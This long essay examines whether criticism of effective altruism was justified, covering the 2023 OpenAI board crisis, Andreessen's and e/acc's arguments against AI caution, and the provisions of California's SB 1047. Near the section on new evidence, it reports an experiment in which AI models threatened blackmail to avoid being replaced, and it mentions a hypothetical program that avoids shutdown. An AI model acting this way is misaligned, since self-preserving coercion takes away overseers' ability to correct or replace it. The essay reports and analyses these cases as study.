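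The letter was so effective because of Microsoft's offer. The directors had the legal right to keep Altman out, but if the staff had followed him to Microsoft, the board would have been left overseeing a company with no employees. Many employees also owned equity that would have become worthless if OpenAI had collapsed.

### The investors' complaint

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had one of the angriest early reactions. "If this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup," he wrote, the board had "torched $80B of value" and investors would sue. "Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down. Critics soon dropped Armstrong's "if" and treated the coup as fact.

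Vinod Khosla, a prominent Silicon Valley venture capitalist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in an op-ed for The Information that the wrong directors can ruin a company. He mocked "fancy titles" such as Toner's at Georgetown, which he thought gave people a false sense that they understand how entrepreneurs innovate. He blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" for endangering benefits such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He wrote that founders like Altman take risks and sometimes go wrong, but that the good ones do far more good than the bad ones do harm.

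Khosla opened the op-ed by disclosing that he was the first venture investor in OpenAI, and the author note repeated that his firm, Khosla Ventures, had a stake. During the crisis, he had posted that the firm wanted Altman back and would support "whatever he does next." Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* placed several of OpenAI's investors at the center of the campaign to rehire Altman.

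Khosla's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but his op-ed offered no evidence about why the directors had acted. He inferred their motive from their associations and attributed the "religion" to the whole board, although D'Angelo and Sutskever had no clear connection to EA. His argument about founders doesn't depend on EA either. If the benefits of good founders outweigh almost any risk, the board would have been just as wrong to dismiss Altman whatever its members believed.

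Khosla's complaint contains three charges: that the directors acted from ideology, that they were incompetent, and that a nonprofit should not have had so much power over a company worth tens of billions of dollars. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others, and only the first is directly about EA.

### Why the directors did it

Sutskever appears to have been the first director to want Altman gone. He confirmed in testimony covered by Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) that he had been considering it for at least a year. In an earlier deposition, taken in October 2025, he said he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam," an opportunity the three departures gave him.

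Sutskever discussed his complaints with the three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo and sent it to all three in a disappearing email. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. When asked in the deposition what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination." The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* suggests that the two directors without known EA ties, Sutskever and D'Angelo, did the most to prepare the case against Altman.

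Most of the screenshots came from Murati. She testified in 2026 that she worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

The directors with EA ties gave much the same reasons. Toner said there was no single cause. In video testimony quoted in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), she described a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley spoke of lies, resistance to oversight and alarm among senior managers, and said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

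Some of the details come from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a biography of Altman. In thezvi's summary of her account, Altman didn't tell the board that OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT, or that he personally owned the company's investment fund, an arrangement he called temporary. He also told the directors that an internal safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one.

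The most important dispute may have been about Toner herself. In October 2023 she published an academic article that criticized OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic, and Altman wanted her off the board. According to Hagey, he told Sutskever that McCauley agreed Toner should go, though McCauley had not said so. Even Sutskever thought the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point he supported asking her to leave. A reasonable person could therefore agree with Altman about the article and still object to how he tried to remove her.

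Altman told the court that he had not tried to mislead the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings," California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reported. Four former colleagues (Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley) testified that he had lied to or misled them, according to Musk's lawyer in an exchange described by The Mendocino Voice.

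OpenAI's own investigation also attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. The law firm WilmerHale conducted it, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. It also found that the directors' public statement had been accurate, that they had the authority to dismiss Altman, and that his conduct did not oblige them to.

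All of these witnesses have interests that could bias their accounts. Toner and McCauley are defending their own controversial decision. Sutskever now runs a competing AI company, but he had little to gain by damaging OpenAI because he also has a stake in it, which he put at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). WilmerHale was working for directors who had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI released only a summary of the firm's findings, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, and a finding that safety wasn't the problem helps a company that sells AI products. But the old and new boards had opposite reasons to slant their accounts, and neither says that EA ideas or a wish to slow AI down caused the dismissal.

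Safety played some part in the crisis, since some of the alleged lies were about safety reviews. Sutskever's memo included a claim that Altman had misquoted the company's lawyers to get a model called GPT-4 Turbo past the internal safety board. According to California Insider's account of Nadella's testimony, directors cited safety protocols alongside dishonesty. A director who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe will take a false statement about a safety check more seriously than one who thinks of the check as paperwork, so EA may have made Toner and McCauley less forgiving. But Schizer, whom nobody has linked to effective altruism, also thought that no board of an organization with OpenAI's mission could tolerate such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

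### What happened after the vote

The best evidence for the ideological charge is what the directors did after they fired Altman. The outline became public within days, and Sutskever later gave the details in his deposition.

At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent, or "something to the effect of that," though he thought she had put it even more bluntly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he didn't think OpenAI was in them.

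This is close to what OpenAI had promised, though it sounds fanatical to an investor. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI first. If a nonprofit exists to benefit humanity, its survival is only a means to that end. But closing OpenAI in November 2023 might not have benefited humanity, because its staff would probably have carried on the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board to supervise them.

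The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that either Toner or Anthropic made the first approach over the weekend, and that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive," Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

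OpenAI's lawyer pointed out in the deposition how closely these people were connected. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky had helped lead, and Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. A critic could reasonably find it troubling that a director with such connections favored giving the company to a competitor whose safety work she had just praised in print. None of this shows that the directors removed Altman to arrange a merger. Sutskever had wanted him out for a year and opposed the merger, and D'Angelo, who had no such connections, apparently didn't object to it.

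The trial didn't settle any of this. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and now owns a rival AI company, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explained, so they made no finding on whether Altman had been honest with the board. Musk, a leading figure of the tech right, had based part of his case on the accounts of two directors whom Silicon Valley had dismissed as EA zealots.

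### "Amateur city"

The charge of incompetence has held up much better. Nadella told the jury that the dismissal was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned." WilmerHale found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters.

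Much of his own memo, for example, was secondhand. He had written that Altman was forced out of the startup incubator Y Combinator for similar behavior, based on what Murati said another executive had told her. He never checked with that executive. In the memo he suggested several people, by name, for the directors to speak to, but he doesn't know whether they did. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people involved himself, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He still seems to believe the memo's main claims, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge."

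The directors' silence did even more damage. According to thezvi, they were counting on Murati's support and kept quiet largely to avoid exposing her as their source. Yet even when they asked her to replace Altman, they didn't tell her why they had dismissed him. She soon sided with the staff. Nadella couldn't get a clear explanation either. The directors had a 52-page file of complaints but gave the public only a few sentences, so other people supplied their motives. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* called the lack of communication "an own goal," but doubted that the episode as a whole was EA's failure.

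Khosla's remark about fancy titles suggests one way EA could be to blame for bad boardroom practice. A movement that prizes analysis and commitment to a cause might put clever, like-minded people on boards when it should look for people who have fired a chief executive before. The FTX Future Fund's "shoestring" operation makes that criticism hard to dismiss. But D'Angelo had run a technology company for years and made the same mistakes as the others. Sutskever badly misjudged the staff even though he worked with them, and testified that he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way.

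### Should a nonprofit have that much power?

Investors who disliked OpenAI's structure had a serious argument. Four directors with no duty to protect investors' money could quickly wreck a company that hundreds of people had built and outsiders had put billions into. Ordinary companies make directors answer to shareholders partly to prevent this. OpenAI's founders rejected that arrangement because shareholders might push the company to release something dangerous. McCauley testified that she had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" about a structure that was meant to resist pressure from investors.

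OpenAI's investors had accepted these terms. They could fairly say the structure was a mistake, but not that the directors had cheated them by using a power OpenAI had disclosed. Altman had told interviewers that it was important for the board to be able to fire him.

Jaan Tallinn, a longtime EA donor who had also invested in AI companies, told Semafor that November that the crisis "highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes," and that the world should not rely on them to work as intended. Given his ties to both EA and the industry, this sounded like an admission. Tallinn, who was speaking for a report on the AI industry's turn against EA, added that he was still confused about what had happened, but that traders on a prediction market now expected the episode to have been bad for AI risk. This was weak evidence because such markets are small and easy to manipulate.

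Some effective altruists objected to treating Tallinn's remark as a repudiation of EA, and its wording supports them. He was criticizing *voluntary* governance, in which a company promises to restrain itself and a few well-meaning directors hold it to the promise. The obvious alternative is legal restraint, which a company can't undo by threatening to move its staff to Microsoft. Khosla and Tallinn could agree that OpenAI's board had failed and still want opposite things as a result.

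### The settlement

D'Angelo kept his board seat, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost theirs. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined. In March 2024 OpenAI added three more directors who had run or advised large organizations, and Altman returned to the board. Microsoft got an observer's seat. Musk's lawyer questioned Altman in court about his conditions for returning to OpenAI, which included replacing the old directors and giving Nadella a say over the new ones.

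D'Angelo kept his board seat, which is striking because he had voted for the dismissal and had probably asked for the memo that led to it. He may have kept it because the old directors wanted someone to stay and he was acceptable to both sides. But EA had already become a liability at OpenAI before the dismissal, so some people were ready to blame it when the board acted. Two days earlier, executives had discussed their fear that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists." A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle* cited reports that Sutskever had been told of a plan to remove effective altruists from the board, starting with Toner. In Hagey's account, Peter Thiel had also warned Altman over dinner that "the EAs" had taken over OpenAI and that safety advocates would destroy it.

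If this was a purge, it was incomplete. The person who started that forum discussion changed its title after learning that Summers thought well of EA.

The new board strengthened OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers, reforms that someone worried about bad governance would ask for. Investors wanted more, and those who joined a $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't convert to a more conventional for-profit structure within two years. OpenAI reorganized in 2025, and the nonprofit kept formal control and a stake that OpenAI's lawyer valued at about $200 billion during the trial. Schizer thought the nonprofit had given up a good deal of value without properly working out what it was getting in return. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, wrote that by April 2026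 the board was pressing the company harder to deliver returns to investors, and saw little chance of another sudden dismissal.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on an OpenAI team that prepared for the risks of AGI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with AI safety. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team and another working on how to keep very capable AI under human control, and Campbell left.

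### How much hostility did the facts justify?

By 21 November 2023, an observer with no stake in OpenAI could have known that four directors, two of them linked to EA, had dismissed a successful chief executive, refused to explain themselves and nearly destroyed the company. That was enough to conclude that the directors were bad at their jobs. The employees' open letter of 20 November also accused the board of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission," and the press reported the board's approach to Anthropic that same week. An observer could therefore suspect, but not conclude, that the directors had an EA motive, especially since effective altruists had spent years warning about AI and Shear, the board's choice for interim chief executive, had said publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe.

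The public evidence at the time, though, suggested that the board had not dismissed Altman over safety. In its statement, the board questioned his candor. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision came from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not from any problem with safety practices. Shear wrote early on Monday that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Neither man was defending the board's conduct or had much reason to protect it. Anyone who declared that week that EA had attempted a coup was going well beyond the evidence, and some of those people had money in the company.

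The later testimony makes that story a less likely explanation of why the board acted. It also adds detail to two facts that EA's critics could already cite in 2023: the remark about destroying the company, which Sutskever attributed to Toner, and the talks with Anthropic, which he said she favored more than any other director did. These facts suggest that at least one director put the mission, as she understood it, far ahead of OpenAI's survival. An investor who reads the deposition today could reasonably decide never to fund a company with such a board.

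That is a good reason to avoid this form of governance, and perhaps to keep people with Toner's views off corporate boards. But it gives little reason to think that AI is safe, or to oppose a law that would apply equally to every developer. It also has little to do with the great majority of effective altruists, who had no say in what OpenAI's board did.

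## Did the critics simply disagree about the dangers of AI?

Marc Andreessen attacked the case for AI safety twice before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). Neither argument depends on what effective altruists did at FTX or OpenAI. If he is right, slowing AI down would be a terrible mistake even if every effective altruist were honest and every board competent.

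### Andreessen's argument, step by step

Andreessen believes that everything good follows from economic growth, which can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that rich countries are losing population and resources have limits, so only technology can keep growth going forever. He adds that the public gets most of the benefit. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators capture about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio."

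This is a good argument for technology in general. His examples, such as vaccines and electric light, did make life much better. But Nordhaus's figure is an average over past innovations, so it can't show that any particular new one is safe, and someone could accept the whole argument and still want to ban leaded gasoline.

Andreessen expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so he holds anyone who slows it down responsible for the deaths it would have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder." Traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year. If AI could halve that, to pick a number, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. Nobody would know which people AI would have saved, so politicians have little reason to consider them.

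Effective altruists should recognize this reasoning, since they compare charities in much the same way. Nick Bostrom even worked out what would be lost through delay in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, though he counted people who might live in the distant future. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth more than ten million years of delay.

You can reach a milder version of Bostrom's conclusion by counting only people alive today. With eight billion people on Earth, a year's delay that led to 600,000 deaths would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.0075 percentage points, or about one in 13,000. So the argument against delay works only if the danger is extremely small or delay would do almost nothing to reduce it.

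Fortune (2023) objected that Andreessen was attacking a position hardly anyone held, and asked who was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine. The pause letter of March 2023 supports this objection, since it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. But the objection is only partly convincing, because medical researchers may need the largest general-purpose models.

A lot therefore depends on whether AI could have aims of its own. Andreessen says it can't, because animals have motives only because of billions of years of competing to survive. AI has no such history, and he thinks it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply in the newsletter of another venture firm, Point Nine, ridiculed the inference that AI can't have goals because it isn't alive. A chess program isn't alive either, but it reliably picks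 moves that help it win. The program in Holden Karnofsky's 2016 example, which avoids shutdown because shutdown would end its reward, needs a goal only in the sense that the chess program has one.

Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated the June essay, saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thought Andreessen had dodged the question by calling his opponents a cult. He also noticed that Andreessen described AI as "infinitely compassionate" when discussing it as a tutor for children, but as mere code when discussing whether it was dangerous.

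Andreessen had a stronger case when he asked for evidence. In June 2023, people who feared a loss of control over AI could offer mostly arguments and small laboratory examples. It is reasonable to want more than that before restricting a useful technology.

He did accept one of the five dangers he discussed, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI for defense, because he thought stopping the spread of "math and code" would take a totalitarian state. He believed the greatest risk was that China would come to dominate AI.

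The last step in his argument is that precaution is itself dangerous, and his best example is nuclear power. He says that opponents of nuclear energy invented the precautionary principle to stop it, and calls the result perhaps the worst mistake in Western society in his lifetime. The history is doubtful, since legal scholars usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy of the 1970s. But coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so the fear of reactors probably did lead to many deaths. The comparison fails if AI safety advocates are right that an AI disaster could be permanent, because the world can recover from a reactor accident.

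The list of enemies in his manifesto goes far beyond AI. It includes "stakeholder capitalism," "trust and safety," the United Nations' "Sustainable Development Goals" and "the limits of growth," which he treats as parts of a "demoralization campaign" lasting six decades. He also lists regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels, and says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. Someone who believes all this would probably have opposed EA's work on AI no matter who was doing it.

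### The movement that named itself against EA

Andreessen ended the manifesto with a list of "patron saints" headed by two anonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, whose owners had helped found effective accelerationism. Beff Jezos announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022, in a post he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost," according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

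In July 2022 Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the Crooks fluctuation theorem in physics. According to this theorem, a process is e<sup>ΔS/k</sup> times as likely as its exact reverse, where ΔS is the entropy the process produces and k is a constant. (Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out.) This is why eggs break but don't unbreak. The physicist Jeremy England used related mathematics to suggest that matter can organize itself to absorb and disperse energy from its surroundings, which might help explain life.

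Beff Jezos and bayeslord infer from this that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy. They regard evolution, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly good ways of doing so. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The physics doesn't support that conclusion. The theorem compares a process with its own reverse, and it can't be used to determine whether a future with AI laws is more likely than one without. In England's work, the outcome also depends on how easily matter can get from one arrangement to another, so the arrangement that disperses the most energy won't necessarily be the one that results. And even if the universe did tend toward growth, that wouldn't make growth good. One reader replied below the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's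 cancer because nature will put the nutrients in her body to good use.

They argue against regulation by borrowing Fisher's theorem from biology, which says that a population's average fitness improves faster when its members vary more in fitness. They say that regulators who impose a single approach reduce variety and so slow down learning, and that regulators also rely on crude models of a system too complicated for anyone to predict. This is close to the standard economic case for markets, and it applies well to most products. But variety helps a population because the rest survive when some members fail, so the argument doesn't apply if one failed experiment could kill everyone.

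Beff Jezos and bayeslord mention EA only once, to contrast their view with the "anti-AGI factions of EA." That phrase implies that they objected less to other factions. Elsewhere, according to Mother Jones, Beff Jezos called giving to charity "a waste" because a charity doesn't sustain itself and grow as a corporation does, and he told people to invest in startups instead. Someone who believes that will object to EA's bednets as well as its AI research.

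The founders did say they supported work on making AI safe for people. Bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering," but added that "we also want the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose."

Andreessen adopted the label of effective accelerationism without sharing the movement's premises. He thinks AI is a tool that people will always control. Beff Jezos and bayeslord have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect intelligence to move into machines, which they think could become conscious. On that point they are closer to the people they call doomers than to Andreessen.

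They share Andreessen's confidence in markets. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) consider that confidence more worrying than the movement's faith in technology. They want limits on economic growth, so they would object to Andreessen's first step.

### The weekend the label spread

During the OpenAI crisis, this philosophy became advice about whom to keep off a board. On the Saturday after Altman's dismissal, Andreessen posted "E/acc!" *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) shows that Beff Jezos made the widely quoted remark that nobody would trust effective altruists again. Jezos claimed that infiltration had always been the plan, and told founders to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined." David Sacks, who did not yet have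 a government job, wanted founders and investors to replace OpenAI's directors, and an ordinary corporation to replace the nonprofit.

Some critics already objected to caution in general and saw the crisis as confirmation. *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, an essay posted on the Monday, put AI safety in the same category as Covid lockdowns and climate policy. It described each as an industry of think tanks, consultants and philanthropies, questioned whether such industries do more harm than good, and argued that the response to Covid had left the world less healthy and less safe. The essay treats a laboratory origin for Covid as an established fact, which it isn't. But it makes the same complaint about all three subjects, and AI investments can't explain its objections to lockdowns and climate policy.

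### Critics who belonged to neither side

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, had technical reasons for doubting the danger. He argued that language models, which learn by predicting text, don't understand the physical world well enough to plan as people or even animals do. He also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers could build machines whose goals included limits on their behavior. In 2023 he called fears that AI would threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous." Meta was giving its models away, so it stood to lose from restrictions on open models. But it was also spending heavily on language models, which made his doubts about them awkward for the company.

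Open-source researchers had a narrower objection. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that anyone who wants to restrict open models should show how much more harm criminals can do with them than with a search engine and ordinary software. They found that most existing studies hadn't measured this. Their argument doesn't require any faith in growth, and the amount of added harm could change as models improve.

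Another group disliked EA's influence but wanted more regulation. Many researchers who study bias, surveillance and working conditions in AI thought that talk of extinction distracted people from harm the industry was already doing. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists their complaints, including a lack of evidence for catastrophe and the narrow, privileged backgrounds of the people predicting it. Some of these researchers disliked accelerationism just as much. Timnit Gebru, one of the best known, called the founders of e/acc "absolutely bonkers" when they announced the movement.

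Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who had donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to combine the two sides' arguments. In *My techno-optimism*, published six days after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, he accepted much of Andreessen's case that technology is good and that delaying it does harm. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it could become more capable than people and displace them. He also distrusted plans to put AI under the control of a few companies or a world authority.

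Buterin's alternative was "d/acc," in which the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized or democratic. It means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, and being more careful with the rest. The two kinds are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds security flaws can help someone fix them or break in. Still, Buterin showed that an optimist who made a fortune in technology could take the danger seriously without trusting the people who warned about it.

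### Conviction or veneer?

In his June essay, Andreessen told readers to judge the sincerity of people who warn about AI while building it by their actions. His own actions match his words. He says AI is good, and his firm had invested in dozens of AI companies, according to Mother Jones. But those investments don't show whether he believes what he says, because someone who cared only about money would have made them too.

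The dates of the two texts are more helpful. Both appeared before SB 1047 was introduced, but Congress was already considering rules when Andreessen published his manifesto. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that he was due to speak at a Senate forum on AI on 24 October, eight days after the manifesto appeared. The e/acc *Notes* are better evidence of conviction, because they were written anonymously months before ChatGPT existed, when few politicians were thinking about AI.

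Verdon has a financial interest too. His startup, Extropic, had raised about $14 million to develop chips for running AI models, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). Fortune (2023) reported that he has also defended the power of billionaires by likening it to "proof-of-stake voting," a cryptocurrency system that gives more say to people who hold more coins.

Molly White, a writer known for criticizing cryptocurrency, thinks effective altruism and accelerationism are both a thin cover for ambition and greed. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed soon after the OpenAI crisis, she argued that either philosophy can justify almost anything its followers want to do. An effective altruist can take a lucrative job at a harmful company and promise to donate the salary, while an accelerationist can call any product progress. Both philosophies assume that extremely powerful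 AI is coming soon, which she considers convenient for companies that would rather not discuss bias or badly paid workers. She also asked where to find the former billionaires who had adopted one of these philosophies and decided they couldn't justify their wealth.

She acknowledged that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have pledged to give away most of their fortune, are at least a partial answer to her question. It is harder to think of an example among accelerationists, although people who believe that investing does more good than charity have little reason to give their money away.

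Nadia Asparouhova explained the appeal of e/acc differently in The New Atlantis. Many people who adopted the label didn't work on AI. She thought they were reacting to years of public hostility toward technology companies after the 2016 election, and to seeing colleagues ask for limits on their own work. In an informal Twitter poll, self-described accelerationists split about evenly between left and right. That split is consistent with people joining to regain some pride in their jobs, a motive White's account leaves out.

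White's argument also has a logical problem. If greed explains both the wish to slow AI down and the wish to speed it up, it can't explain why the two sides fell out. It may explain what they have in common, including the habit of treating AI as the most important thing in the world. An obvious possible explanation for the quarrel is a real disagreement about the danger.

### How the critics met new evidence

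People who sincerely disagree about a danger should pay attention to new evidence about it. In June 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which it gave models from several companies access to the email of a fictional firm. When the emails showed that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair, many of the models threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options and knew of no such case in real use, so a skeptic could reasonably call it role-play. But the experiment showed that the models can make blackmail threats, a risk that ordinary appliances don't pose.

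That August Sacks, by then the White House adviser on AI, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." He pointed out that several companies had models of similar ability, whereas some safety advocates had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the rest far behind. This was a proper argument from evidence, but it addressed only one of the ways AI might be dangerous, since there could still be some models that nobody controls even if many are competing.

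LeCun reacted differently in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. When a US senator called for regulation, LeCun told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture." That remark challenged Anthropic's motives but did not settle what the hackers had done. Andreessen had conceded in 2023 that this kind of misuse was possible.

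LeCun staked his career on his technical view, leaving Meta to start a company that would build AI on a different basis from language models. Language models have nonetheless kept improving. By 2026, according to O'Neill and colleagues, AI systems matched or exceeded the average person on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics, and some could act without human intervention. This counts against the idea that language models would soon reach their limits, but it doesn't refute LeCun's other claim, that a very capable machine needn't want power.

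Buterin became more specific about caution in January 2025, when he proposed making people who use, deploy or develop AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He still called himself a techno-optimist, but this delay would be far more drastic than the pause Andreessen had condemned.

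On 1 January 2026 Andreessen's firm, a16z, reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023) under the heading "Perennial." It also reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). Futurism's *Sand Bagged* recounted that when the podcaster Joe Rogan asked him to "sell" AI, Andreessen stumbled and then began talking about Isaac Newton and alchemy. He had used the same image in the manifesto, where he wrote that AI makes "sand think." He did not name an observation that would change his own mind about the danger in either of his 2023 texts, although he had demanded one from the doomers.

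## How far did safety regulation threaten the critics' businesses?

Andreessen's two essays of 2023 made a general case for AI and for technology as a whole. In August 2024 his firm argued against a particular bill, SB 1047, and this time it brought up its investments. a16z (2024) told Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator from San Francisco who had introduced the bill that February, that it managed funds with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers and that the bill would hinder innovation and investment in AI. If the critics were mainly defending their businesses, that should be visible in the fight over SB 1047, so it helps to know what the bill would have cost them.

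### What the bill required

The legislature passed the final version of SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the rules applied only to a "covered model." A model trained from scratch was covered if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, was covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost over $10 million. A state agency would reset the computing thresholds from 2027, but only the legislature could change the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation.

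Before training a covered model, a company had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol that explained how it would test for dangers. It had to publish the protocol, minus any trade secrets. It then had to run the tests and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm." Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or something comparably grave. Harm done with information that an ordinary person could get elsewhere didn't count.

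From 2026 the company would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. A senior executive would have to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Employees who reported dangers would have legal protection.

If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also sue for damages, and could seek an injunction before any harm occurred. But the developer's duty was to take "reasonable care," the usual standard in negligence cases, so a company that took sensible precautions would not automatically be liable for a disaster.

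Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost exactly $100 million. The bill would then have treated four companies as follows, if the three start-ups were all fine-tuning an open model that was itself covered:

| Company | Operations | Duties as a developer | Highest penalty for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that spends $1 million on fine-tuning | 10<sup>24</sup> | None | None |
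| Start-up that spends $12 million on fine-tuning | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | None | None |
| Start-up that spends $40 million on fine-tuning | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | All | $4 million, if only the fine-tuning counts |
| Laboratory that spends $150 million on a new model | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | All | $15 million |

The start-up spending $12 million is exempt only because computing is expensive. If the price fell by two-thirds, the same money would buy 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the company would have to comply. The start-up spending $1 million would stay exempt however cheap computing became. In the summer of 2024, even the one spending $40 million would not yet have had to comply, because according to Wiener no publicly released model had used 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

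The bill was less clear about the responsibility of the company that built the original model. It required the company to consider what others might do by modifying the model, and one clause was apparently meant to keep the company responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned cheaply. Read literally, though, that clause covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so lawyers could have argued for years about what it meant.

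### Who was behind it

In California, outside groups that propose a bill and campaign for it can become its official sponsors. According to the California State Senate, SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), according to KQED. CAIS, led by Dan Hendrycks, was behind the 2023 statement on extinction.

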